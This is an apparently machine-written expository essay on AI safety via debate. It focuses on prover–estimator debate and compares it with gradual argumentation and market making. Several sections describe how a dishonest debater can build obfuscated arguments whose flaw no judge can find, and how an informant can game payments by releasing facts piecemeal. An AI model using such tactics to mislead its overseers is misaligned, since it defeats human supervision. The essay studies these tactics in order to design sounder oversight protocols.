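# Probabilities on Subclaims in Recursive AI Debate, Compared with Gradual Argumentation

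## Claim trees, hidden flaws and graded arguments

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the people who train them. Two systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. In recursive versions, the debaters keep breaking a large claim into smaller ones until the judge can check what is left. Some recent versions also require one debater to assign a probability to each smaller claim.

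Gradual argumentation is an older field within the formal study of argument in computer science. It also attaches numbers to connected arguments, but it uses a fixed formula, rather than a contest, to calculate a claim's number from the numbers on the parts that bear on it. Both approaches raise the questions of how doubt about the parts of an argument should turn into doubt about its conclusion, and how far off the conclusion's number can be if the numbers on the parts are slightly wrong. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two.

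### Recursive debate

People can train a system by showing it what to do or, where they can't do the task themselves, by scoring what it does. But some answers have flaws that no human scorer would notice. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for those cases. Two agents, typically copies of one model, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The scheme relies on the conjecture that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

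In the opening example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. Neither lists every argument for or against either place. The full case for an answer is a tree of all the points and counterpoints, far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows a single path down it. If both agents play well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as the result of one game between two strong Go players is evidence about who is better, even for a spectator who couldn't judge the moves.

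A counting problem shows the recursive form more exactly. Suppose one debater, the prover, asserts that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are actually eight. She has to support this with subclaims, smaller claims from which the large one follows: five primes up to 10, and four from 11 to 20. The sum is correct, so if the total is false, at least one subclaim is false too. Her opponent can count the primes in each range, and he disputes the five. She splits that claim into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and he disputes the two. The judge checks the five numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and the prover loses. The disputed figures appear in a sample debate in *Writeup*, the account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019. The general procedure comes from Irving and colleagues, whose prover keeps halving the range until the judge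 has one number to test, which takes only twenty halvings for a range of about a million numbers.

The aggregator is the agreed rule for judging a claim from the truth or falsity of its subclaims. In the counting game it is AND, because the prover's case succeeds only if both of her counts are right. For a collection of evidence, it might be a majority vote. With AND, the opponent needs only one false subclaim and doesn't have to answer the rest.

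To study how much debate can help a weak judge, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question. They proved that, with perfect play, debate settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Judging answers directly, without debate, settles only problems whose solutions are quick to check. They call the result an analogy, and it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters because the opponent must know, at every split, which part is false. It is easy to overlook in the counting game, since anyone can count the primes up to 20.

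### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. Such arguments are now called obfuscated arguments.

The clearest example, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), again involves prime numbers. A prover claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly exposes composite numbers without finding their factors, so both debaters can be confident that she is wrong. She defends her claim by dividing the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals and asserting that each contains no factor of x. If the range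 stops at the square root of x, which is far enough to determine whether x is prime, exactly one of the ten assertions is false.

To choose the right interval in every round, the opponent would have to locate a factor of x, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers of this sort (RSA encryption depends on that). If the prover has cut the range into ten intervals that look equally likely to hold the factor, the opponent has a one in ten chance of picking correctly, and after six such rounds his chance of still being on the right path is one in a million. The prover has done almost no work, since she can divide the range without knowing where the factor is.

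Barnes and Christiano gave a simpler version with only two ranges and a particular number, RSA-2048, but they did not think this example would defeat a debate. The honest side could explain to the judge that the proof behind the primality test is fairly easy to check, so someone would probably have found any mistake in it, while searching for factors is hopeless. Failing to find a flaw is therefore evidence for the argument that uses the primality test, but not for the argument about factors. They worried that arguments in other subjects may not differ in a way the judge can use.

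They also described a way to defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, then asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the implication is false, and if A is false, the implication holds trivially. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each assertion can be split again in the same way with a new even-odds statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

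Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge, that perfect play can require more computation than the debaters have. The new observation, from debates between people, was that a dishonest debater could often create this situation in ordinary language. Barnes and colleagues used short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the answer argued before a judge who did not know the physics, one honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent around an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, or used "the iceberg" to mean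 the ice alone in one sentence and the ice plus its air bubble in the next.

Barnes and Christiano could fix some of these problems by changing the rules. Debaters had less room to dodge when they had to dispute one explicit subclaim at a time. Cross-examination dealt with shifting meanings by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent saved from earlier in the debate, which cannot know which interpretation has since become convenient. With human debaters, a teammate kept away from the later exchanges can stand in for the copy. None of these changes solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying, and there was no easy way to find the flaw short of reading every node of the tree.

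Honest arguments looked uncomfortably similar. The researchers drew up two honest trees for comparison, and each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. The debaters' widest disagreement at the bottom of these trees was roughly 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater there, which the researchers thought was probably asking too much.

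In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can do this. She said they had come up with a number of such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to feel pessimistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that obfuscation arises naturally and that some debates may tend to end up there. The experiments support the first point, since the debaters ran into such arguments while disputing physics, with no cryptography involved. However, the experiments provide no success rate for such arguments, and in physics puzzles the people who constructed the arguments also judged them hard to tell from honest ones.

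### What the judge can and cannot guarantee

In both honest and obfuscated debates, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who insists that it must go wrong somewhere. Any step the judge samples will be true in an honest debate and almost certainly true in an obfuscated one.

Suppose the rule is that a flaw nobody can point to doesn't count. Then the obfuscating prover wins, and the debate lacks soundness, the guarantee that a prover who is wrong does badly. Suppose instead that a general suspicion is enough to reject an argument. Then a dishonest opponent can sink any long argument by voicing one, and the debate lacks completeness, the guarantee that a prover who is right and honest does well. (Doing well or badly here means the reward a debater can expect on average, so neither guarantee promises the right verdict in every single debate.)

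Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if picking branches at random would have turned up a flaw. This holds when the argument is small, or when it is robust enough that it takes many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. They suspected that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up recursion and using protocols in which a debater writes out the whole argument.

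### From the flaw to the probability

The opponent in the primality debate does know that exactly one assertion is false, but he doesn't know which. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, all of which must be right for the conclusion to follow, and both debaters know that exactly one step is wrong but have no idea which. The opponent can't identify the wrong step, but he can say that each step has a 19 in 20 chance, or 0.95, of being right.

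Brown-Cohen and colleagues build a protocol around this second question. (Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.) The prover still splits the claim, but her opponent, now called the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims instead of choosing which to dispute. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and must commit to whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. A flaw that neither player can find no longer protects the prover. She will most likely choose a true subclaim, where the estimator's 0.95 is only 0.05 from the truth, and an error that small earns her very little.

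Code review gives some intuition for why the estimator's task is easier. Finding a bug by reading a large program is hard, but a reviewer can often judge from the program's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If the program fails in a way that neither side can trace, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims made for it, and the program's author can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

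Low probabilities can also hurt an honest prover. Some correct arguments fail if the probability of each step is lowered slightly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject them. They prove soundness for every argument a prover might try, but completeness only when the prover can find a decomposition of the claim that tolerates small errors.

Irving and colleagues had already suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. They saw that attacking one weak point proves little against an argument that pools many weak pieces of evidence. With stated confidence levels, an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other side had overstated it. They wanted experiments first, because people often judge probabilistic arguments poorly. Barnes and Christiano later had to decide how to score the probabilities. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is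 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the better answer once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best expected score for stating the probability he actually believes.

They also found that one number per claim may not be enough. Suppose a dishonest argument needs both A and B, and the honest debater is sure that one of them is false but can't tell which. He gives each 50%. That is his marginal probability for each claim, meaning its probability taken alone. What he believes about the two together is his joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false:

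| A | B | What the honest debater believes | Two unrelated claims at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 | 0.25 |
| true | false | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| false | true | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| false | false | 0 | 0.25 |

The two right-hand columns have the same marginals, but the dishonest conclusion, which needs both A and B to be true, has probability zero in one column and a quarter in the other. A joint distribution determines its marginals, but different joint distributions can share the same marginals. Barnes and Christiano handled this by having debaters answer each question assuming that the arguing side's earlier answers were true, so the honest debater says 50% for A and then 0% for B given A. The estimator of Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the whole joint distribution, which can require many probabilities. Two subclaims have four combinations of true and false, and the twenty steps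 of the proof have 1,048,576.

### Arguments as a weighted graph

Gradual argumentation represents arguments as nodes in a graph. A link from one node to another is an attack if the first argument counts against the second, or a support if it counts in its favour. Each node also has a base score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much credit the argument deserves before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. The graph with its scores is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, where "quantitative" refers to the scores and "bipolar" to the two kinds of link.

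A gradual semantics is a formula that computes a final strength for each node in a graph of supporting and attacking arguments. Suppose that "a trial found a benefit" is the only argument supporting the claim "this drug works", and that "the patients knew which treatment they were getting" attacks the trial argument. The attack weakens the trial argument, which then lends less support to the claim. How much less depends on which of several formulas is used.

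Gradual argumentation resembles debate in that small claims sit beneath larger ones, and each has a number that affects the claims above it. But a base score need not be a probability. It can represent the reliability of a source or the votes of an audience, and the final strength takes its meaning from the base scores. The graph also lacks an aggregator in the sense used for debate, which is a rule fixing which combinations of true and false subclaims make the claim above them true. Instead, links have a direction and a sign, and the formula uses these and the base scores to calculate the strengths. Two people who agree on the graph and the formula will get the same strengths without needing an opponent or a judge.

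### Nine trials and twenty steps

Two small cases show how the approaches differ. The first adapts an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who ask whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug when two thirds of the studies do. This version keeps the proportion but has only nine trials. A reader judges that six favour the drug and three do not, and each judgement has a 0.1 probability of being wrong, whichever way it went. The claim is that most of the trials, meaning at least five, truly favour the drug.

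In debate terms, each of the nine trials has a subclaim that it truly favours the drug. Six subclaims have a marginal probability of 0.9 and three have 0.1, and the aggregator is majority. One mistaken reading among the six favourable trials still leaves a majority of five, so overturning the claim takes at least two mistakes there, and more if the reader has also misjudged an unfavourable trial. The marginal probabilities don't determine whether the mistakes are independent. They might be if different people carefully read each trial, but if one reader misunderstood an outcome measure that several trials share, those readings would be wrong together. Both cases are compatible with a 0.1 chance of error per trial, and distinguishing them requires the joint distribution, which has 512 entries.

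When the same case is drawn as a graph, the six favourable trials support the claim and the other three attack it. Each trial can take a base score of 0.9, the chance that the reader got it right. The claim also needs a base score, which the description doesn't include, but 0.5 is a natural neutral choice.

The other case is the twenty-step proof, now without assuming that anyone knows of a flaw in it. Its aggregator is AND, so the conclusion fails if even one step is bad. This is harder to represent in a graph, because drawing each step as a node that supports the conclusion records only that the step counts in the conclusion's favour, not that the conclusion fails without it.

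## The rules and payoffs of prover–estimator debate

A prover–estimator debate has one round for each layer of subclaims, then a last round in which the judge answers a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it as a zero-sum game, so the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The depth d and the ratio r determine the size of the rewards. The depth is the number of layers of subclaims between the main claim and the judge. The ratio is 1/ρ, where ρ limits how large an error in a claim can result from small errors in its subclaims. For the nine trials, ρ is 3, so r is 1/3.

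### One debate from start to finish

The opening comes before anyone splits anything:

1. The prover declares the main claim true or false.
2. The estimator gives his probability that the main claim is true.
3. A random draw that neither debater can influence turns this probability into a single "true" or "false". If he said 0.7, the draw comes out true seven times in ten.
4. The prover receives r^(d+1) if the draw agrees with her answer, and nothing if it doesn't.

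The rounds then count down from d to 0. Each round has a current claim, which is the main claim to begin with, and a probability that the estimator has already given for it. In round k, unless k is 0:

1. The prover makes a call on that earlier probability. She says that it is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
2. She lists the subclaims that are supposed to settle the current claim.
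3. The estimator gives a joint distribution for them.
4. A random draw from this distribution picks one combination of true and false subclaims, and the aggregator turns the combination into 1 (the current claim is true) or 0 (it is false).
5. The prover receives r^k × call × (aggregator's output − earlier probability).
6. She picks one subclaim to pursue. It becomes the current claim of the next round, and its marginal probability becomes the earlier probability.

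In round 0 there is nothing left to split. The prover makes her call as before, the judge says whether the claim holds, and the reward is call × (judge's answer − earlier probability). The multiplier has disappeared because r^0 is 1. A player's payoff is the sum of all these rewards. (The summary of the rules in the paper leaves the initial reward out of that sum, but the proofs include it, and the argument wouldn't work otherwise.)

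The prover asserts that the aggregator, given the true values of her subclaims, returns the right answer for the claim above them. She never asserts that the subclaims are true, so in the drug case she can list all nine trials, including the three that count against her.

The protocol draws truth values at random because an aggregator such as majority takes true or false as inputs rather than probabilities. A single draw is noisy, but over many debates the aggregator's output averages to the probability that the estimator's joint distribution implies for the current claim.

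In the last round, the prover has to give the judge something to check. In the formal version, the whole tree of claims rests on a long proof that nobody reads in full, and each of the smallest claims concerns a few places in it. The prover has to fill in those places without seeing any of the debate so far. Otherwise she could fill in the same place differently depending on the path the debate took. Suppose one branch of her argument needs a certain number to be even and another needs it to be odd. If she knows which branch she is in, she can give the convenient value each time, and the judge, who sees only one branch, can't notice. Without that context she has to commit to one value, so all her possible answers in the last round belong to a single proof. Cross-examination in the earlier human debates relied on the same idea.

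### What the rewards compare

Probabilities are compared with the truth only in round 0. Until then, the reward in round k depends on the difference between two of the estimator's own probabilities for a claim: the one he gave it when it was one subclaim among several, and the one his later distribution implies. Suppose he gives a subclaim 0.3. The prover pursues it and splits it into two parts joined by AND, and his new distribution gives a probability of 0.6 that both parts are true. The difference is 0.3, so the prover gains 0.3 × r^k on average if she called his earlier number too low, and loses the same amount if she called it too high.

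An estimator can therefore be badly wrong for a while without being penalized, provided that its probabilities at each layer agree with those above. But it has to stay consistent down to the bottom layer, where its probability is compared with the judge's answer instead of another of its own probabilities.

The prover has to name the direction of the error because otherwise she could make money out of ignorance. Take the twenty-step proof with one bad step that neither debater can find. The estimator gives each step 0.95, and the prover sends one to the judge. If she were paid for the size of the gap alone, she would get 0.05 when the step is good, which happens 19 times in 20, and 0.95 when it is bad. That is 0.095 on average for picking a step at random. Under the actual rule she must choose a side first. If she calls 0.95 too low, she gains 0.05 nineteen times and loses 0.95 once, which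 comes to exactly zero, and calling it too high comes to zero as well. To earn anything, she has to know something about the step that the estimator's number leaves out. (That the estimator can find such numbers in general, at a reasonable cost, needs a proof of its own.)

The same proof shows why the rules require a joint distribution. The estimator knows that the conclusion doesn't follow, so he gives it probability 0. If he then treated the twenty steps as independent at 0.95 each, they would all be true with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. That contradicts his 0, and a prover who had called the 0 too low would gain. If he instead says that exactly one step is bad, the AND of the steps is false in every draw, which is consistent with his 0.

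### The nine trials as a debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no numerical example of their protocol, but we can calculate one from the rules. Suppose six of the nine trials really favour the drug and three don't, and the prover knows which. The main claim, that at least five favour it, is true. There is one layer of subclaims, so d is 1. The two rounds have multipliers of 1/3 and 1, and the initial reward is (1/3)², or 1/9.

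Against an honest estimator, the prover answers "true", the estimator gives the claim probability 1, the draw matches her answer, and she receives 1/9. The estimator then gives the six favourable trials probability 1 and the other three probability 0. These probabilities agree with one another and with the judge, so neither round changes her payoff, which stays at 1/9 (about 0.111). If she had answered "false", she would have ended with 0.

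Now suppose the estimator wants to deny the claim and gives it a probability of only 0.2. The prover then gets her initial reward only one time in five, which cuts its average to 0.022. But in round 1 the estimator has to say something about the trials, and the prover has already called his 0.2 too low.

To stay consistent, he needs a distribution in which the majority fails with probability 0.8. As before, the majority fails only if at least two of the six favourable trials are wrong, so the expected number of wrong favourable trials must be at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Spread evenly, that is 1.6/6, or about 0.267 per trial. Misjudging the three unfavourable trials doesn't help him, because mistakes there only help the majority. At least one favourable trial must therefore have a marginal probability of about 0.733 or lower when the truth is 1.

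The prover pursues that trial and says its probability is too low. The judge reads the trial and agrees that it favours the drug, so the prover collects 1 − 0.733 = 0.267. With the 0.022 from the opening, the prover's total is about 0.289, well over twice what the estimator would have lost by being honest.

He might prefer to give in sooner. Having said 0.2 for the main claim, he could tell the truth about every trial. The judge then has nothing to correct, but the majority now comes out true in every draw. His 0.2 is off by 0.8 in a round with a multiplier of 1/3, and he pays 0.8/3, which is 0.267 again. He could also go halfway, or make his story about the trials even gloomier than his 0.2 requires:

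| What the estimator does | Opening | Round 1 | Round 0 | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 0.2, then tells a matching story about the trials | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |
| Says 0.2, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Says 0.2, then a story in which the majority holds with probability 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.289 |
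| Says 0.2, then a story in which the majority always fails | 0.022 | −0.067 | 0.333 | 0.289 |

The prover has a negative payoff in a round only in the last row. She has called 0.2 too low, and the estimator's next story implies a probability of 0. But that story requires two wrong trials in every draw, so the probability of each favourable trial drops to about 0.667, and the prover gains more from the judge's answer than she lost in that round. These totals assume that the estimator spreads his errors as evenly as he can. If he concentrates them on a few trials, the prover picks the worst one and gains more.

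Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive the general bound in their completeness proof. If the estimator's first probability is off by ε, lying leaves the estimator worse off than honesty would have by at least (r^d − r^(d+1)) × ε. Here that is (1/3 − 1/9) × 0.8, or 0.178, the gap between 0.111 and 0.289.

### Why the stakes grow

The multipliers make the totals agree. Between the main claim and the trials, the estimator can shrink the error by at most a factor of three, from 0.8 to 0.267. The stakes rise by the same factor, so the estimator gains nothing by waiting.

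If the opening and every round had the same payoff rate, the estimator would gain a lot by waiting. An honest estimator would lose 1 in the opening. One who said 0.2 and gave a matching account of the trials would lose 0.467 in total: 0.2 in the opening, nothing in round 1 and 0.267 to the judge. He would therefore do better by denying a true claim. More layers would increase his advantage, because each gives him another chance to split one large error into several small ones.

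The factor of three is specific to this aggregator and this set of facts. It is the value of ρ for the nine trials, which means that if no favourable trial is misjudged with probability above ε, the majority fails with probability at most 3ε. For an AND of twenty true steps, ρ is 20. An estimator can make the conclusion fail in every draw by calling one randomly chosen step false, while being off by only 0.05 on each step. The stakes would have to grow twentyfold per round to compensate.

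Growing stakes make the reward for a correct answer very small in deep debates. With ρ at 3 and six layers, the initial reward is 1/2,187, while a single bad call in front of the judge can lose nearly 1. Training would have to detect the small, steady difference among the large swings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with ordinary recursive debate in which the opponent, unable to find the flaw, challenges subclaims at random. With q subclaims per round over d layers, training would have to run about q^d debates to see the flaw exposed once, whereas in their protocol the number needed for a useful signal grows like ρ^d. With ten subclaims, six layers and a ρ of 3, that is on the order of 729 debates instead of a million. If each claim is an AND of ten true subclaims, ρ is 10 and the advantage disappears.

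### Who chooses the subclaim

In the original recursive protocol, the opponent chooses which subclaim to dispute, so he needs to know where the mistake is. Suppose that only four of the nine trials favour the drug, and the prover claims a majority by listing five as favourable. One of the five is listed wrongly, but neither debater can tell which. The opponent has to guess, and four times out of five the judge checks a correctly listed trial and the prover wins a debate she should have lost.

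Under the new rules, the estimator gives the main claim probability 0 and says that exactly one of the five subclaims is bad, which puts each of them at 0.8. The prover must now choose which subclaim to send to the judge, but she doesn't know whether 0.8 is too high or too low for the one she picks, so she gains nothing on average. She also gains nothing from the opening. The debaters know the same things in both versions, but the new rules change which of them needs to know more to win.

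An honest prover therefore has to know her own argument well. She won the nine-trial debate because she could see which of the estimator's probabilities was furthest from the truth. The completeness guarantee assumes that she can answer every subclaim in her decomposition correctly.

The estimator has a narrower job than a debater in the original proposal. Unlike the two agents who debated the holiday, he never proposes his own answer or responds to an argument with another argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would like a later protocol to restore this exchange, among other things. For experiments with language models, they suggest getting the estimator's probabilities either by sampling several answers and counting how often the model calls a subclaim true, or by reading off the probability the model assigns to its next word.

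### Bets and prices in other proposals

Others had already suggested settling arguments by having one party state a probability and letting someone else profit from moving it or betting against it. *Of arguments and wagers* (paulfchristiano, 2020) describes a scheme of this kind that Paul Christiano had written up in 2014. Alice and Bob disagree, and Judy, who has little time, has to decide between them. She asks each at what odds they would bet on what she would conclude if she heard the whole argument. If they give nearly the same odds, she takes those odds as her answer and doesn't hear the argument. If each is 60% sure of winning, she can sell each a $60 ticket that pays $100 if its holder wins. She collects $120, pays the winner $100, and keeps $20 as compensation for listening. She can use the same procedure for claims that come up along the way.

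This is recursive, and the judge doesn't have to look at most of the tree. But both sides state probabilities, and they bet on Judy's opinion. Judy combines the smaller claims herself, whereas the prover and the estimator use an agreed aggregator. Christiano wanted each bet among N similar claims to risk no more than about 1/√N of a player's total, so that luck wouldn't decide the outcome, but prover–estimator debate deliberately makes the last bet the largest.

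In Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, a buyer pays a single informant for changing her mind. The buyer could cheat by refusing to admit that the evidence convinced her, so Grace suggests tying the buyer's official belief to an action or a bet. Christiano later found that an informant who plans ahead can exploit the payments by releasing information in small pieces and being paid for each. Suppose he has one fact that would raise the buyer's probability by 0.3 and another that would lower it by 0.2. He is paid for a change of 0.1 if he reveals them together, but for changes totaling 0.5 if he reveals them one at a time.

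The proposal most similar to prover–estimator debate is probably *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020). One model, the market maker, predicts what a human will think of a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the trader, writes an argument meant to shift that prediction as far as possible. The market maker predicts again after seeing the argument, and the two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. Training rewards the market maker for predicting the human's final opinion and the trader for the size of each shift. After training, the developers keep only the market maker.

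The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose that shares paying $1 if a claim is true cost 50 cents, and a trader has an argument that will raise the claim's probability to 0.8. Each dollar he spends before presenting it buys two shares, which will then be worth $1.60 on average. If his argument will instead lower the probability to 0.2, he can make the same profit by buying shares that pay $1 if the claim is false. A stable price is one that no available argument would move, so it serves as a forecast of what the human would think after hearing everything relevant.

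Both schemes have one party who states probabilities and another who earns money when they turn out to be unstable, but they differ in most other respects:

| | Market making | Prover–estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the probability is about | The human's final opinion on the whole question | The truth of the main claim and of each subclaim |
| How the challenger earns | By moving the prediction in either direction | By calling correctly which way a number is wrong |
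| What fixes the last number | The human's opinion after reading all the arguments | The judge's answer to one small question |
| Whose answer developers want to use | The party who states probabilities | The challenger |
| Main condition | Neither model plans beyond its current step | The prover can find a decomposition that tolerates small errors |

Hubinger's condition on planning is meant to stop traders from releasing information in pieces, since a trader who cares only about the current step has no reason to hold anything back. Hubinger argues that such short-sightedness would be useful for safety in any case, and that it should be easier to verify than the kind of short-sightedness that debate needs, where an agent may plan within a debate but not across debates. Prover–estimator debate doesn't need the condition for this purpose, because a prover gets nothing for moving the estimator's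 number. The rules are also meant to let her lose one round in order to win a later one, as in the last row of the nine-trial table.

In its basic form, market making has no subclaims, so the human must read and weigh every argument that matters. A commenter on the post objected that in debate, the judge only has to see which side is better, and the result can stand for an argument tree exponentially larger than the transcript. Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the market maker's predictions on smaller questions. For example, to total a long list of numbers, the trader would quote the market maker's predicted totals for the two halves, and the human would check a single addition.

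This makes market making recursive too, but the commenter pointed out that the quoted predictions might support each other in a circle. A wrong prediction that 2 + 5 is 8 could rest on a wrong prediction that 8 − 5 is 2, which could in turn rest on the first. Hubinger thought the human could in principle insist on smaller and smaller questions. The commenter doubted that people could do so outside arithmetic, because in other subjects it often isn't clear which question is smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circles by definition, since each claim in their decomposition rests only on claims one layer down and the lowest layer rests on the judge. But the definition doesn't give the prover a method for finding such layers in an untidy subject, so the commenter's doubt applies to their protocol as well.

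Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified form of market making on sixteen language models. The same model played both market maker and trader, giving a judgement with a probability and then arguing against it. This repeated for up to ten judgements, or until the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. They measured how much more often the final judgement was right than the first, on five sets of factual, common-sense and ethical questions. Results varied a lot by model. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, gained between 11 and 18 percentage points on every set, while the larger gpt-oss-120b gained half a point on one set and became less accurate on the other four.

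These figures are weak evidence about the incentives, because Gho and colleagues prompted the models but did not train them. No trader received a reward for moving a probability, and the paper assumes that both players act in good faith. A model that gets up to ten attempts may also improve on its first answer without a trader's help.

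## Why the prover cannot exploit a well-matched estimator

In the twenty-step proof with one hidden flaw, a prover who can't find the flaw only breaks even against an estimator who gives each step a probability of 0.95. Splitting one of the steps doesn't help her. If she breaks it into twenty smaller steps, and any flaw is just as hard to find there, the estimator gives each smaller step 0.9975. Nearly all of the smaller steps are true, and on those his estimate is off by only 0.0025.

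Now suppose the prover knows slightly more than the estimator, for example that the flaw is somewhere in the first ten steps. She can say that the estimator's probability for any of the last ten is too low and gain 0.05 every time. The estimator stops this by giving the first ten steps 0.9 each and the last ten 1. He still can't find the flaw, but his probabilities now reflect everything she knows about it. The soundness proof of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that some estimator can do this against any given prover, up to a small error and with limited computation.

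### Telling the estimates from the truth

The proof needs a definition of estimates that a prover can't exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt one from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), in which Dwork, Kim and colleagues asked when outcomes simulated from a predictor's probabilities look like real ones.

A test, in this sense, is a function that takes a question with its subclaims, one combination of truth values for them, and the estimator's distribution. It returns a number between −1 and 1. Average the test over many questions twice, once with the correct truth values and once with values drawn from the estimator's distribution. His probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test in a chosen family,

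|average with correct values − average with drawn values| < δ

where δ is a small tolerance. The family contains the tests that the prover could carry out herself, meaning small circuits that consult her strategy a few times.

For the twenty steps, one such test picks a step at random and returns 1 if it is among the last ten and marked true, and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.5 with the correct values and 0.475 with values drawn from a flat probability of 0.95, a gap of 0.025. If δ is 0.01, the flat estimates fail and the estimates of 0.9 and 1 pass.

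The flat estimates fail even though they are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 95% of the claims given a probability of 0.95 are true. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) likewise calls a predictor perfectly calibrated exactly when its predictions paired with real outcomes have the same distribution as its predictions paired with outcomes simulated from them. A test of calibration therefore uses only the prediction and the outcome, not the step. The prover beats an estimator who is merely calibrated because she sees the step.

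Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires calibration within each of many groups as well as overall. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this amounts to passing tests that are also given the groups a case belongs to. One such group could be "the first ten steps". The estimator in a debate must meet a still stronger condition, because his distribution covers combinations of subclaims and the tests may use anything the prover can compute about them.

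### Correcting the estimates until no test works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such estimates exist by describing a procedure that would produce them:

1. Begin by giving all 2^q combinations of truth values for the q subclaims the same probability.
2. Look for a test in the family with a gap of at least δ. If there is none, stop.
3. If the test averages higher on the truth than on the estimator's draws, raise the probability of each combination in proportion to the test's score for it. If it averages lower, do the reverse.
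4. Replace the result with the nearest set of numbers that forms a proper probability distribution, and return to step 2.

Each test that reveals an error in the estimator's probabilities also shows how to correct it. The test about the last ten steps would raise their probabilities from 0.95 towards 1, and a similar test about the first ten would lower theirs towards 0.9.

This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of guesses when an opponent can choose the penalty after seeing each guess. Over T guesses, the method's average penalty exceeds that of any fixed answer by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. Here the penalty is the gap that the test found. The truth is a fixed answer with a penalty of zero, because no test finds a gap between the truth and itself, so the average gap must shrink towards zero as the corrections go on. But the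 procedure continues only while each gap is at least δ, so the number of corrections is at most on the order of 2^q/δ².

That limit doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. It also doesn't depend on the number of tests, which is useful when the family includes whatever a large neural network can compute.

Nobody can actually run the procedure, because measuring a gap requires the correct truth values, and for obfuscated subclaims these might take an exponential amount of computation to find. The finished estimator needs only a list of which tests to apply, in what order and in which direction, and applying the list takes comparatively little computation. The proof shows that a short enough list exists, but not how to find it. In practice, developers would have to hope that training the estimator finds something about as good.

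### The soundness bound

The prover could compute her reward in any round, so it counts as a test. We can therefore replace the estimator's draws with the correct truth values and change her average reward by less than δ. With correct values, the aggregator returns the right answer for the current claim. Her reward then depends only on how well she can tell which side of the truth the estimator's earlier probability was on. This is also a test of the distribution he gave one round before, so it gains her less than δ. She therefore gains at most 2δ in a round, on average.

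In the opening, the same reasoning puts her reward within δ of what she would get if the random draw always came out true for true claims and false for false ones. Adding everything up gives the soundness half of their main theorem, Theorem 6.1. For every prover strategy there is an estimator who holds her to

average payoff ≤ (probability that her answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is the total of the small gains he fails to prevent. A prover who is always wrong can expect at most η.

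In the nine-trial debate, an honest prover gets a reward of 0.111. A prover who gives the right main answer on only 80% of questions gets at most 0.089 plus η. Lying on the other 20% therefore lowers her reward by at least 0.022 minus η, which guarantees a loss only if η is below 0.022. The honest reward shrinks in deeper debates, so η must also shrink to guarantee a loss.

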